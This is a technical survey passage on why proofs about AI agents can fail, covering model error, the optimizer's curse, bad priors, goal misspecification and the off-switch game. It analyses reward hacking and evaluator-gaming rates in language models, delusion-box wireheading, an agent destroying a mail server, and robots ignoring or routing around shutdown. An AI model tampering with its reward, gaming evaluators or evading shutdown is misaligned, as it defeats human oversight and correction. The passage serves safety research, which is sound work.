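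seL4's assumption that nobody has tampered with the hardware would then depend on the agent's own choices. To justify it, engineers would have to include the hardware in the model and prove that the agent never damages or alters it. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself, includes axioms about its own hardware. Failure rates measured on other computers would be of little use, because those computers were not searching for actions that change their own memory. Running three copies of the agent would not solve the problem either, since all three could choose the same harmful action.

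## When the agent's model of the world is wrong

Even with a sound proof about its decision procedure, an agent can still do badly if its world model is wrong. How badly depends on the size of the model's errors, how far ahead the agent plans and how many plans it considers.

### How small errors add up

The standard result on this question is the simulation lemma from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn to earn rewards. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the lemma to work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh on how agents should explore.

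Suppose an agent acts for H steps and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation, and its value is its average total reward. The agent's model has the correct rewards, but its next-state probabilities are off by up to e in total variation. This means that, for any state and action, the probability the model assigns to any set of next states differs from the true probability by at most e.

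Now compare one policy in the model and in the world:

1. Both start in the same state, so the expected reward at the first step is the same.
2. Each step adds at most e to the gap between the model's probabilities for the current state and the true ones. After t steps, the gap is at most te.
3. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the expected reward after t steps also differs by at most te.
4. Over the whole run, the difference is at most e(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)), which equals eH(H − 1)/2.

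The agent picks the policy with the highest value in its model. At worst, it overestimates that policy by eH(H − 1)/2 and underestimates the truly best one by the same amount. It therefore loses at most eH(H − 1) by trusting the model. For e = 0.001, the figures are:

| Steps (H) | Highest possible reward | Most the agent can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 |

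An error of one in a thousand is harmless over ten steps, but over a thousand steps the bound allows the agent to lose almost everything, so it guarantees very little.

The bound is this large partly because the derivation counts some errors twice, even though a run in the world can diverge from the run in the model only once. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the probabilities in the world and in the model overlap. At least a fraction 1 − e of the overlap remains after each step, which limits the difference in a policy's value to H − (1 − (1 − e)^H)/e. For a thousand steps this is about 368, and the most the agent can lose falls from 999 to about 735.

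They also prove that nobody can improve on this limit for a policy's value. Imagine a machine that earns 1 at every step until it breaks down permanently, which it does with probability 0.001 per step. If the agent's model leaves out breakdowns, it predicts a total of 1,000 over 1,000 steps, but the machine earns only about 632 on average. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvements must come from how engineers train the model, since better analysis of the gap won't provide them.

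A planner can tolerate wrong values if it still ranks its policies correctly. But *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that if an agent can vary the probabilities of its actions freely, even within a small range, any wrong model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies exactly as the world does and models in which all policies are equally good.

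Many of these reversals are trivial, so the paper also works out how far ahead an agent can plan before a serious one becomes possible. Call a reversal serious if the model prefers one policy by more than r and the world prefers the other by more than r. No serious reversal can occur if the horizon is at most

> ((1 + r) + √((1 − r)² + 4r/e)) / 2

This is an "effective" horizon for an agent that gives later rewards gradually less weight. With e = 0.001 and r = 1, it is about 33 steps. A model ten times more accurate extends it only to 101 steps.

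*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that a mistaken reward function could produce any such reversal in an agent with a perfect model. So someone who knows only that the agent ranked two policies wrongly can't tell whether its model or its reward function was wrong.

### Why searching for the best plan makes it worse

The simulation lemma assumes that the error is at most e in every state. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) objects that realistic approximations often break down outside particular regions. An agent that considers only familiar plans may never leave those regions. One that searches widely will find plans that leave them, and it will choose those plans when the errors make them look good.

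*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave a simple version of this effect its name. Suppose an agent has several options, each with a true value of 0, and estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the agent chooses the option with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error in its favour.

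| Number of options | Average estimate for the chosen option | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 |

The more options the agent considers, the more it will overestimate the one it picks.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the curse makes the agent's estimate too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make its decision bad. In the table, all the options are equally good, so the agent loses nothing by its choice. If the agent knows nothing else about the options and all its estimates are equally reliable, picking the option with the highest estimate is still the best it can do.

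The choice itself suffers when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose the agent has ten untested options with a true value of 0, and another option that it knows is worth exactly 1. At least one of the ten estimates will exceed 1 about 82% of the time, and the agent will then give up a certain 1 for an option worth 0. With a thousand untested options, it will almost always do this. A proof that the agent follows its decision procedure, which is to take the option with the highest estimate, would be correct in every case.

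Agents that plan with learned world models face the same problem. *Second Thoughts* (2026) warns that the highest-scoring plan may exploit errors in the model, and that searching through many alternatives can favour such plans. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls this a central concern for agents trained on imagined experience, because they may adapt to the model's flaws. *Dream-MPC* (2026), however, found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on a task in which an agent swings up a two-part pendulum. The paper attributes this to a short planning horizon and suggests that replanning at every step also helped.

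Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction. Before choosing, the agent combines each estimate with a prior, which describes how good such options usually are. If true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and the errors have standard deviation n, then

> corrected value = m + (s² / (s² + n²)) × (estimate − m)

The noisier an estimate is, the more it shrinks towards the average. Suppose the agent believes that the values of untested options have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With n = 1, an estimate of 3.2 shrinks to 0.64, and the agent correctly prefers the option worth 1. If the prior and the error model are right, the chosen option will on average be worth what the agent expects.

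The correction requires the agent to know how uncertain its estimates are and how much true values vary. If the agent believed that s was 2, the same estimate would shrink only to about 2.6, and it would again choose an option worth 0. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) makes the method more flexible by letting the spread of the prior differ between options. But the agent still needs a prior, and its figure for n will not account for flaws in its world model that it doesn't know about.

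### Hypotheses that leave out the truth

A Bayesian agent learns by assigning probabilities to several hypotheses about the world and raising the probability of those that predict its observations well. The usual guarantees for this method assume that one of the hypotheses is true.

Suppose the controller of the reservoir gate considers only two hypotheses, that storms come on 1% of nights or on 50% of nights, and initially gives them equal probability. The true rate is 12%. After 100 nights with 12 storms, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 520,000 to 1 in favour of 1%, because it fits the data much better than 50% does. The controller is now almost certain of a rate that is one twelfth of the true one, and more data will make it more certain. It keeps the gate closed, although the true rate is above the 1/11 threshold for opening it.

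Appel and Kosoy argue that adding more hypotheses cannot completely solve this problem in the physical world. The world is much more complex than the agent inside it, so any set of hypotheses that included an exact description of the world would be far too large to use. The problem is worse when there are other agents, because a player's best response to a set of possible opponents may lie outside that set. Two players who reason alike may then each fail to consider what the other will do. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs sets of strategies that avoid this. A later section returns to agents whose models leave out the agents themselves.

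### Agents that consider every computable world

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent whose universal prior gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate. It chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but if considering every computable environment were all an agent needed, AIXI should do well in any of them.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the agent AIXI can behave terribly with an unlucky choice of universal prior. There are many such priors, because the probability of each environment depends on the programming language used to describe it.

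The main example is the "dogmatic prior". It can be built for any policy a computer could follow, however foolish. It uses an environment that looks normal as long as the agent obeys the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent ever deviates. The dogmatic prior gives this environment about 100 times the weight it gives an ordinary universal mixture of environments. Reward again lies between 0 and 1, but here it is a weighted average over the future.

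AIXI then believes it will almost certainly get nothing if it deviates. Even if deviating would earn the maximum reward of 1 under the ordinary mixture, its expected reward is at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. AIXI therefore obeys if it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from obeying. As long as it obeys, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so it never gets any evidence against the threat.

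Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and the foolish policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI will follow that policy and earn an average of 1/3, while an agent that guessed at random would earn 1/2. The proof about AIXI's decisions still holds, since each action maximises expected reward under AIXI's prior. AIXI also gets the highest possible score on a well-known measure of machine intelligence if the measure uses the same prior. Leike and Hutter show that with a different universal prior in the measure, the same agent can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

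An "indifference prior" makes all policies equally good for an agent with a limited lifetime, so the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior", which stops a computable version of AIXI from taking any action.

Such priors may seem an unlikely choice, and Leike and Hutter agree that the programming languages behind them are unnatural, but they report that attempts to define a natural one have failed. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what would happen if it acted differently.

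If the agent explored more, it would discover that the threat is false. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions one method, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true. But some threats are real, and Leike and Hutter note that one exploring agent with a proven long-run guarantee must take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can even satisfy the guarantee by falling into a trap, because no policy could do better from there.

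### Why no list of preconditions is complete

Engineers who write a world model by hand face a related difficulty, which the computer scientist John McCarthy called the qualification problem. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy considers how a program could work out what to do from facts written in logic. To conclude that it can cross a river by rowing boat, the program needs premises stating that the boat has oars and rowlocks, that they are unbroken and that they fit each other. However many conditions the programmer lists, someone can always think of another.

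A potato in the exhaust pipe may stop a car from starting. A cautious driver could check the pipe first, but someone might put a potato there while the driver walks round to the door. An agent that had to rule out every such possibility would never start the car.

An engineer could write the premise as "the car starts unless something prevents it". That is certainly true, but it can't be used to prove that the car will start on a particular morning. A premise with a finite list of exceptions is more useful, but it is probably false because the list is likely to omit some.

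McCarthy's proposal, circumscription, is a formal rule for assuming that the only obstacles are those the program can show to exist. The program can then conclude that the boat will cross the river, and withdraw the conclusion if it is given the fact that the boat leaks. This is a sensible way to act on incomplete knowledge, but it is weaker than ordinary proof because a new fact can overturn the conclusion, which never happens to a theorem that follows from its premises by ordinary logic.

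Engineers can also assign a single probability to all the obstacles missing from the agent's model. If a gate motor has failed once in a thousand attempts for unforeseen reasons, they can set that probability at 0.1%. This estimate is reasonable while the agent uses the gate in the usual way, but an agent that searches for unusual plans may soon act in conditions where nobody has counted the failures.

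### Guarantees that cover a set of models

Since no single model is exactly right, an agent can plan for a set of models. For each action, it finds the lowest expected reward under any model in the set, then picks the action for which this minimum is highest. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) represents such uncertainty with a "credal set", a closed and convex set of probability distributions. For an urn with an unknown mixture of red and black balls, the set could contain a distribution for every probability of drawing red from 0 to 1.

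*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gambling machine with two arms. Arm 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change before every round, and an opponent may choose them. Arm 2 guarantees an average of at least 0.4, so the cautious agent always pulls it.

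The guarantee can reduce the reward the agent actually gets. If arm 1 paid out 70% of the time and arm 2 only 40%, the agent would still never switch to arm 1, because past results are no reason to switch when an opponent could change the odds at any moment. It would miss about 300 payouts in 1,000 rounds. The guarantee also fails if the truth lies outside the set. Engineers can make the set larger, but this lowers the guaranteed reward, just as a car programmed to always allow for ice must keep an impractical distance from the car in front.

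Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, combines this caution with learning. Each hypothesis describes the world only partly. Appel and Kosoy imagine a household robot that can predict objects with ordinary probabilities but can describe people's behaviour only as a set of possible distributions. The robot needs only a hypothesis that people's behaviour never contradicts, even if that hypothesis doesn't predict everything they will do.

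The theory measures performance by regret. Let V be the highest average reward the agent could guarantee if it knew which hypothesis was true. Its regret after T rounds is TV minus the total reward it expects to collect. Appel and Kosoy prove that for certain classes of problem an agent can keep its regret roughly proportional to √T. If the constant of proportionality were 1, regret would be 100 after 10,000 rounds (0.01 per round) and 1,000 after a million (0.001 per round). The agent gradually does at least as well as if it had known the right hypothesis from the start.

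Their algorithm takes too long to run on large problems. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found an efficient one for a special case in which the reward is linear and the average outcome of each action obeys unknown linear equations. A simpler version of their learner, with higher regret, works like this:

1. It keeps a region of average outcomes that it currently considers possible.
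2. It plays the action with the best worst case in that region, or an action for which the region contains no outcome at all.
3. It repeats the action many times and averages the results.
4. If the average falls outside the region, it enlarges the region to include it.

The region starts small, so the learner is optimistic at first and becomes more cautious as it observes things it didn't expect. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve them unless P = NP. The problems studied here are much simpler than those a household robot would face.

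Low regret also guarantees less than it may seem to. Regret compares the agent's reward with the best reward it could guarantee, which may be poor. A regret of 100 is compatible with 100 rounds of complete failure if the agent does well in the other 9,900. Those failures are acceptable in gambling, but not when the agent could destroy a dam in one of the early rounds.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a two-armed machine with a possible trap. One arm pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent has to learn which is which. In "risky" worlds, the agent also occasionally loses 1,000 when it chooses the better-paying arm. The infra-Bayesian agent has no specific probability for being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents start with one. The table gives results for agents that always choose the arm they currently rate highest,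 with regret measured against the best policy for the actual world.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Caution helps a lot when the agent would otherwise have been badly overconfident, but it hurts performance considerably when the world is mostly safe. A Bayesian agent with the right prior did equally well in risky worlds and much better in safe ones, so the experiment doesn't show that infra-Bayesian agents do better in general. The new agent's regret also grows in proportion to T, so this implementation doesn't achieve the √T guarantee.

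### Detecting that the model is wrong

An agent can also compare its predictions with what happens and stop trusting the model when the two differ. The runtime monitors for cars do this with equations of motion. For a learned world model, an engineer might track the average prediction error instead, but the average can be low even when the errors that matter are large.

Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, studied world models that predict the screen in Atari games. They paired each imagined run of 60 steps with a real run that used the same actions. They replaced some of the imagined steps with real ones and measured how much this reduced the error in the predicted score. Replacing the few steps around a reward or the end of a game removed a median of 70% of the error. Replacing the same number of random steps removed 17%, and replacing the steps with the largest pixel errors removed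 15%.

The model's predictions looked about as accurate at the decisive steps as at the others. A model could render a whole game of Pong almost perfectly and still miss the moment when the ball touches the paddle. Liu and Tang's result suggests that a low average error is poor evidence that a plan will work. It also suggests that a monitor should check whether the model predicts important events, though Liu and Tang did not test monitors. Engineers would have to decide in advance which events are important.

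*Second Thoughts* looks for signs of trouble before the agent acts. Its method simulates several different plans, and also simulates one fixed plan many times. If the fixed plan's results vary as much as the results across different plans, the variation probably comes from chance rather than the choice of plan, so a high score gives the agent little reason to change course. However, all the simulations use the same model, so if the model always leaves out the same danger, they will agree but all be wrong.

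The agent can limit the effect of model errors by planning only a few steps ahead and then observing the world again, as in *Dream-MPC*. This keeps the horizon H small in the simulation lemma, but a planner that looks ten steps ahead will ignore a flood that its actions cause at step forty. Frequent observation also can't protect against a mistake the agent can't undo. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that a dam will hold, the agent will detect the error only after the dam breaks.

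## When the stated goal is not the intended one

If the utilities in the reservoir gate's program differ from what the townspeople want, the gate can do something they would hate, even with a sound proof, reliable hardware and accurate forecasts.

No proof can rule out a mismatch between the stated goal and the intended one, because a proof compares a system with a formal statement, and an intention is not a formal statement. If the townspeople wrote a second, more careful utility function, someone would still have to judge whether it describes what they want. A proof can help with that judgement, for instance by showing that a draft goal permits something absurd, but people have to decide what counts as absurd.

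A stated goal may omit something people value, refer to a measurement instead of the thing measured, or use terms that lose their meaning as the agent learns more. An agent may also acquire a different goal from the one its designers trained it to pursue, which a later section covers.

### Goals that leave something out

The controller's table gives opening the gate a utility of 0. Suppose the released water always ruins a farmer's field, a loss the townspeople would value at −30, but nobody entered that figure. By the townspeople's values, the gate should stay closed until the probability of a storm reaches 4/11, or about 36%. The program opens it once the probability reaches 1/11, or about 9%. After a forecast of 20%, holding the water has an expected value of −12 and opening the gate has a value of −30. The program therefore opens the gate, which is the worse option, and still satisfies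 its decision proof.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that designing machines to pursue a fixed, known objective will become untenable in real-world applications, because people find it difficult to specify objectives completely and correctly. One of his examples is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, a side effect few people would think to rule out when stating their requirements.

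*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a real case in which an AI agent destroyed its own mail server while trying to keep a secret for someone who was not its owner. It could have asked that person to change their password instead. The paper suggests that the agent also failed to realise that its owner would lose the use of the server, so its action may have come partly from a factual mistake and not only from a missing value.

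### The delusion box

Engineers often define a goal by a measurement because a program can read a river gauge but can't observe the river directly. An agent can then achieve its stated goal by tampering with the gauge. Ring and Orseau model this possibility mathematically in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their agents resemble AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, but differ from one another in what they try to maximise.

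Each action has two parts, and a step goes as follows:

1. The "inner environment", which represents the real world, receives one part of the action and produces an observation.
2. The "delusion box" receives the other part, which is a program, and runs it on that observation.
3. The agent receives the program's output in place of the original observation.

At first the box passes every observation on unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to believe it does, with whatever probability their argument needs.

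Consider an agent that maximises reward. Each observation includes a reward between 0 and 1. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it.

- **If it uses the box:** it can program the box to output a reward of 1 at every step. If there is no box after all, it gets at least 0. Its expected average reward is therefore at least p.
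- **If it doesn't:** it gets r if the box exists and at most 1 if there is no box. Its expected average reward is therefore at most pr + (1 − p).

Using the box is better whenever p > pr + 1 − p, which simplifies to

> p > 1/(2 − r)

If the agent can earn an average of 0.5 honestly, it will use the box once it is more than 67% sure that the box exists. If it can earn 0.9, the threshold is 91%.

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments", which they distinguish from rigorous theorems and proofs. For the reward maximiser, the inequality does follow from their assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that the agent explores enough to discover the box, since an AIXI agent with a dogmatic prior might never try it. Once the agent is sure enough of what the box does, altering the reward is the action that maximises expected reward. A decision proof then offers no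 protection, because it implies that the agent will take that action.

The model includes three other agents:

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it observes | Yes, to output a constant reward of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal early, as judged by its observations | Yes, to fake those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to output a predictable sequence |
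| Knowledge-seeking | How much its observations rule out | Not consistently, because the box hides the world it wants to learn about |

The goal-seeking agent needs very little evidence that the box exists to use it, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps of real work and the box can fake the observations in three, the agent will use the box once p exceeds 1/128.

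In a further version, the environment can also change the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue that, under certain conditions, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent that only tries to survive. The box already supplies the highest possible reward, so the agent only has to prevent changes to the code that operates the box.

They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. Such an agent would at least observe the real world, but it would have no interest in keeping a town dry and might open a dam to see what happened.

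### Utility defined over a world model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that the agent first infer a model of the world from its actions and observations, and then calculate utility from the state of the model. An agent that wanted the real water level to be low would gain nothing by breaking the gauge, because its model would predict that the water stayed high.

One of Hibbard's examples is a world with three bits. The agent can observe two of them, and it scores 1 whenever it guesses the third correctly. The third bit always equals the value that one of the visible bits had a step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can guess it every time. That visible bit follows a rule that fails at random 1% of the time. The agent can also overwrite its own observations, which is a simple delusion box.

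Hibbard proves that an agent with the right model will not overwrite its observations. If it did, it would have to guess from the rule alone. Its guesses would be right 99% of the time at first, but less often as undetected exceptions accumulated, so its expected score would be lower than if it had kept observing.

This is an improvement, but Hibbard offers two examples and no general proof. The argument also depends on the world being partly random. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need observations, so it would have no reason to keep them intact.

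The model must also be accurate. A later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013), gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves while trying to dry their hair.

Connecting the goal to the model is also difficult. If the agent learns its own model, its designers must write the utility function before they know what the model will contain. Hibbard suggests writing it with descriptions that software can match to parts of the model, as in "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The software may find no match or several. Even with a perfect match, the goal would be incomplete if people cared about anything besides John Smith's health.

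### When the agent's concepts change

A stated goal that matches the intended one may also stop matching it when the agent replaces its model with a better one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and its new model may not refer to them at all. Its utility function no longer assigns a number to the states in its model. De Blanc calls the set of states and objects in an agent's model its ontology, and calls this problem an ontological crisis.

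An agent could avoid the crisis by defining its goal entirely in terms of its observations, as AIXI does, because the set of possible observations stays the same when the model changes. But this kind of goal leads an agent to use the delusion box.

De Blanc instead tries to translate the old goal into the new model. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five. An algorithm looks for a way to convert states of each model into states of the other, so that each model predicts the other's movements and observations as closely as possible.

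In the best of ten runs, the algorithm matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and split the new middle position about equally between the two old inner positions. The agent's goal is therefore still to stand at the right end, which seems sensible.

The result would be less clear if the goal had been to stand in the second position from the left. The same translation would give the second of the five positions a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5. Nobody chose that 0.5, and the programmers may never have considered what they would want in a longer corridor. A proof that the agent maximises the translated function could not show whether that function matches what they meant.

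De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also uses only the structure of the two models, so it cannot take into account why anyone wanted the agent at the right end.

### Scoring well without doing the task

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four kinds of failure that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates one of them with a team that picks basketball players by height alone, and the example can be extended to the rest:

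- **Regressional:** height is only loosely related to skill, so the tallest candidate is probably less skilled than their height suggests. The optimizer's curse works in the same way.
- **Extremal:** the relationship changes at the extremes. The tallest people in the world may have medical conditions that make it hard to play.
- **Causal:** changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Thicker soles make players taller but no better.
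- **Adversarial:** someone games the measure, for example a candidate who lies about their height.

The harm from optimizing a measure instead of the true goal depends on the measure's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the highest scores come mostly from error, and among the options with those scores, higher scores go with worse results. A test on ordinary options could easily miss this.

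AI researchers call such behaviour reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into two overlapping categories. In the first, the scoring rule is flawed, and designers have to change what they reward. In the second, the rule is reasonable, but the agent bypasses the task through a bug or omission in the environment, which designers have to fix.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often language models that can use software tools exploit such shortcuts. These are some of its results:

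| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 76.1% | 0.8% |

The highest rate was 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. That model and OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to change a task's constraints to succeed, especially on harder versions. Some models also took shortcuts aimed at the evaluator to improve their measured performance. The benchmark's researchers compare this with behaviour that METR, an independent evaluator, reported in 2025 for OpenAI's o3 in tests involving time or measurement.

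Training may explain part of the difference between models. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by training V3 with reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was only 0.6%. The survey describes this as suggestive, but the comparison covers one family of models, and exploit rates depend heavily on the tasks and on how much of the scoring code a model can see.

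All these models are from 2024 and 2025, so the figures don't measure today's best systems. A rate of 0% on one set of tasks doesn't show that a model would never cheat on others. Even a low rate can matter over many tasks. At 0.9%, an agent would exploit about 90 of 10,000 such tasks.

### An agent that is unsure of its goal

If designers can't write the goal correctly, they might build an agent that takes this into account. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes machines that must pursue people's objectives while uncertain what those objectives are. The hope is that such a machine would let people correct it, because a correction is evidence about what they want.

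Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turn this idea into a theorem. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The robot wants to maximise that value but has only a probability distribution for it. It has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it (worth U) or switch the robot off (worth 0).

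The human knows U, and a rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. By the theorem, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options if the human is rational. It is strictly better if the robot also thinks U could be either positive or negative, with some probability on each.

For example, suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits, the human allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Leaving its off switch alone therefore raises the robot's expected value by 4.

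This is a decision proof, and it has premises about the human and about the robot's beliefs.

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − q) − 4q, or 8 − 12q. This falls below 4 when q exceeds one third, and the robot then does better by ignoring the human.

The limit is lower for a more confident robot. Let G be the expected gain from the cases in which the action is good and L the expected loss from the cases in which it is bad, which are 8 and 4 here. If the robot would rather act than switch itself off, it will wait only if q, the chance of a misleading answer, is below L/(G + L). For any q above zero, a sufficiently confident robot will not ask. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of a robot deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It believes the booking is worth between −10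 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. G is then 40.5 and L is 0.5, so the robot will book without asking if q is above about 1.2%.

People sometimes want a machine that its user can't switch off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also warn against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, because that makes it less useful.

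The robot may also have good reason not to wait for a perfectly rational human if each of them knows something the other doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant with some code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

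| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The human and assistant do better if the assistant runs code for 1.0 without asking and waits only with code for 2.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information can make the assistant wait less often.

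### If the prior is wrong

These examples assume that the robot's beliefs about what people want are reasonable. Suppose instead that its designers overlooked the bad case, so that it gives probability 1 to the action being worth +10. Waiting is then no better than acting, and it is worse if the human ever makes mistakes. Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero, so when the human reaches for the switch, the robot can only conclude that the human has made a mistake.

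*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a similar example. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory behind the off-switch game. A risky action is worth 2 or −50 to a human, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever the human advises and ignores an instruction to shut down. In half of these cases, or 5% overall, the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The human never gains more than 2 in the other cases, so on average they lose by using the robot, however well they instruct it.

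This undermines one of the main reasons for the proposal. Designers wanted an uncertain agent because they couldn't write the right utility function, but Neth argues that the right prior over utility functions is presumably just as hard to write.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky about this problem. Yudkowsky objects that an uncertain agent could instead prevent people from switching it off, study them until it has nothing more to learn, and then maximise whatever function it has arrived at. If its prior leads it to the wrong function, its earlier uncertainty will not have helped.

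Russell replies that continuing to observe is itself an action the agent can propose. If the agent isn't sure that people would allow it, it should ask, and if the action is certain to be harmless, there is nothing to worry about. An agent could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true one a probability of zero, which they should never do. Even if they did, the agent might settle on a function so close to the true one that people got 99.9% of the possible benefit, which would probably be far more than they could achieve alone. He also compares a method for learning values to an algorithm for square roots, which is much easier to write down than the root of a trillion-digit number.

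Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly simpler than the values themselves. But he believes every rule anyone can currently state would make the agent learn a function so far from those values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

Russell is right that a prior is easier to specify well than a utility function, since it can include many wrong answers as long as it gives enough weight to the right one. But agents' priors often contain no accurate hypothesis about the physical world, and human values may be no easier to cover. The prior must also describe how people's behaviour reflects their values, including when they lie or make mistakes. The 99.9% figure is less reassuring than it looks because it measures how close the results are, while designers can compare only the functions. Two functions that agree on ordinary cases may rank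 extreme outcomes very differently.

Researchers have made practical progress where they control the set of possible goals. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes Assistance Zero, an assistant that helps people effectively in the building game Minecraft, where there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a game, designers can make sure that the true goal is one of them.

Carey suggests adding a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the agent, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the prior. Engineers could verify the module's code even if they couldn't verify the agent's goal. In the example with the sign error, the human could recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it took the risky one. The human would gain 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and lose nothing in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky outcome by a route on which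 nobody can press the shutdown button, it will take that route, making the average negative again. A correct proof about the module's code would therefore protect people only if the agent had no reason to avoid, damage or remove the module.

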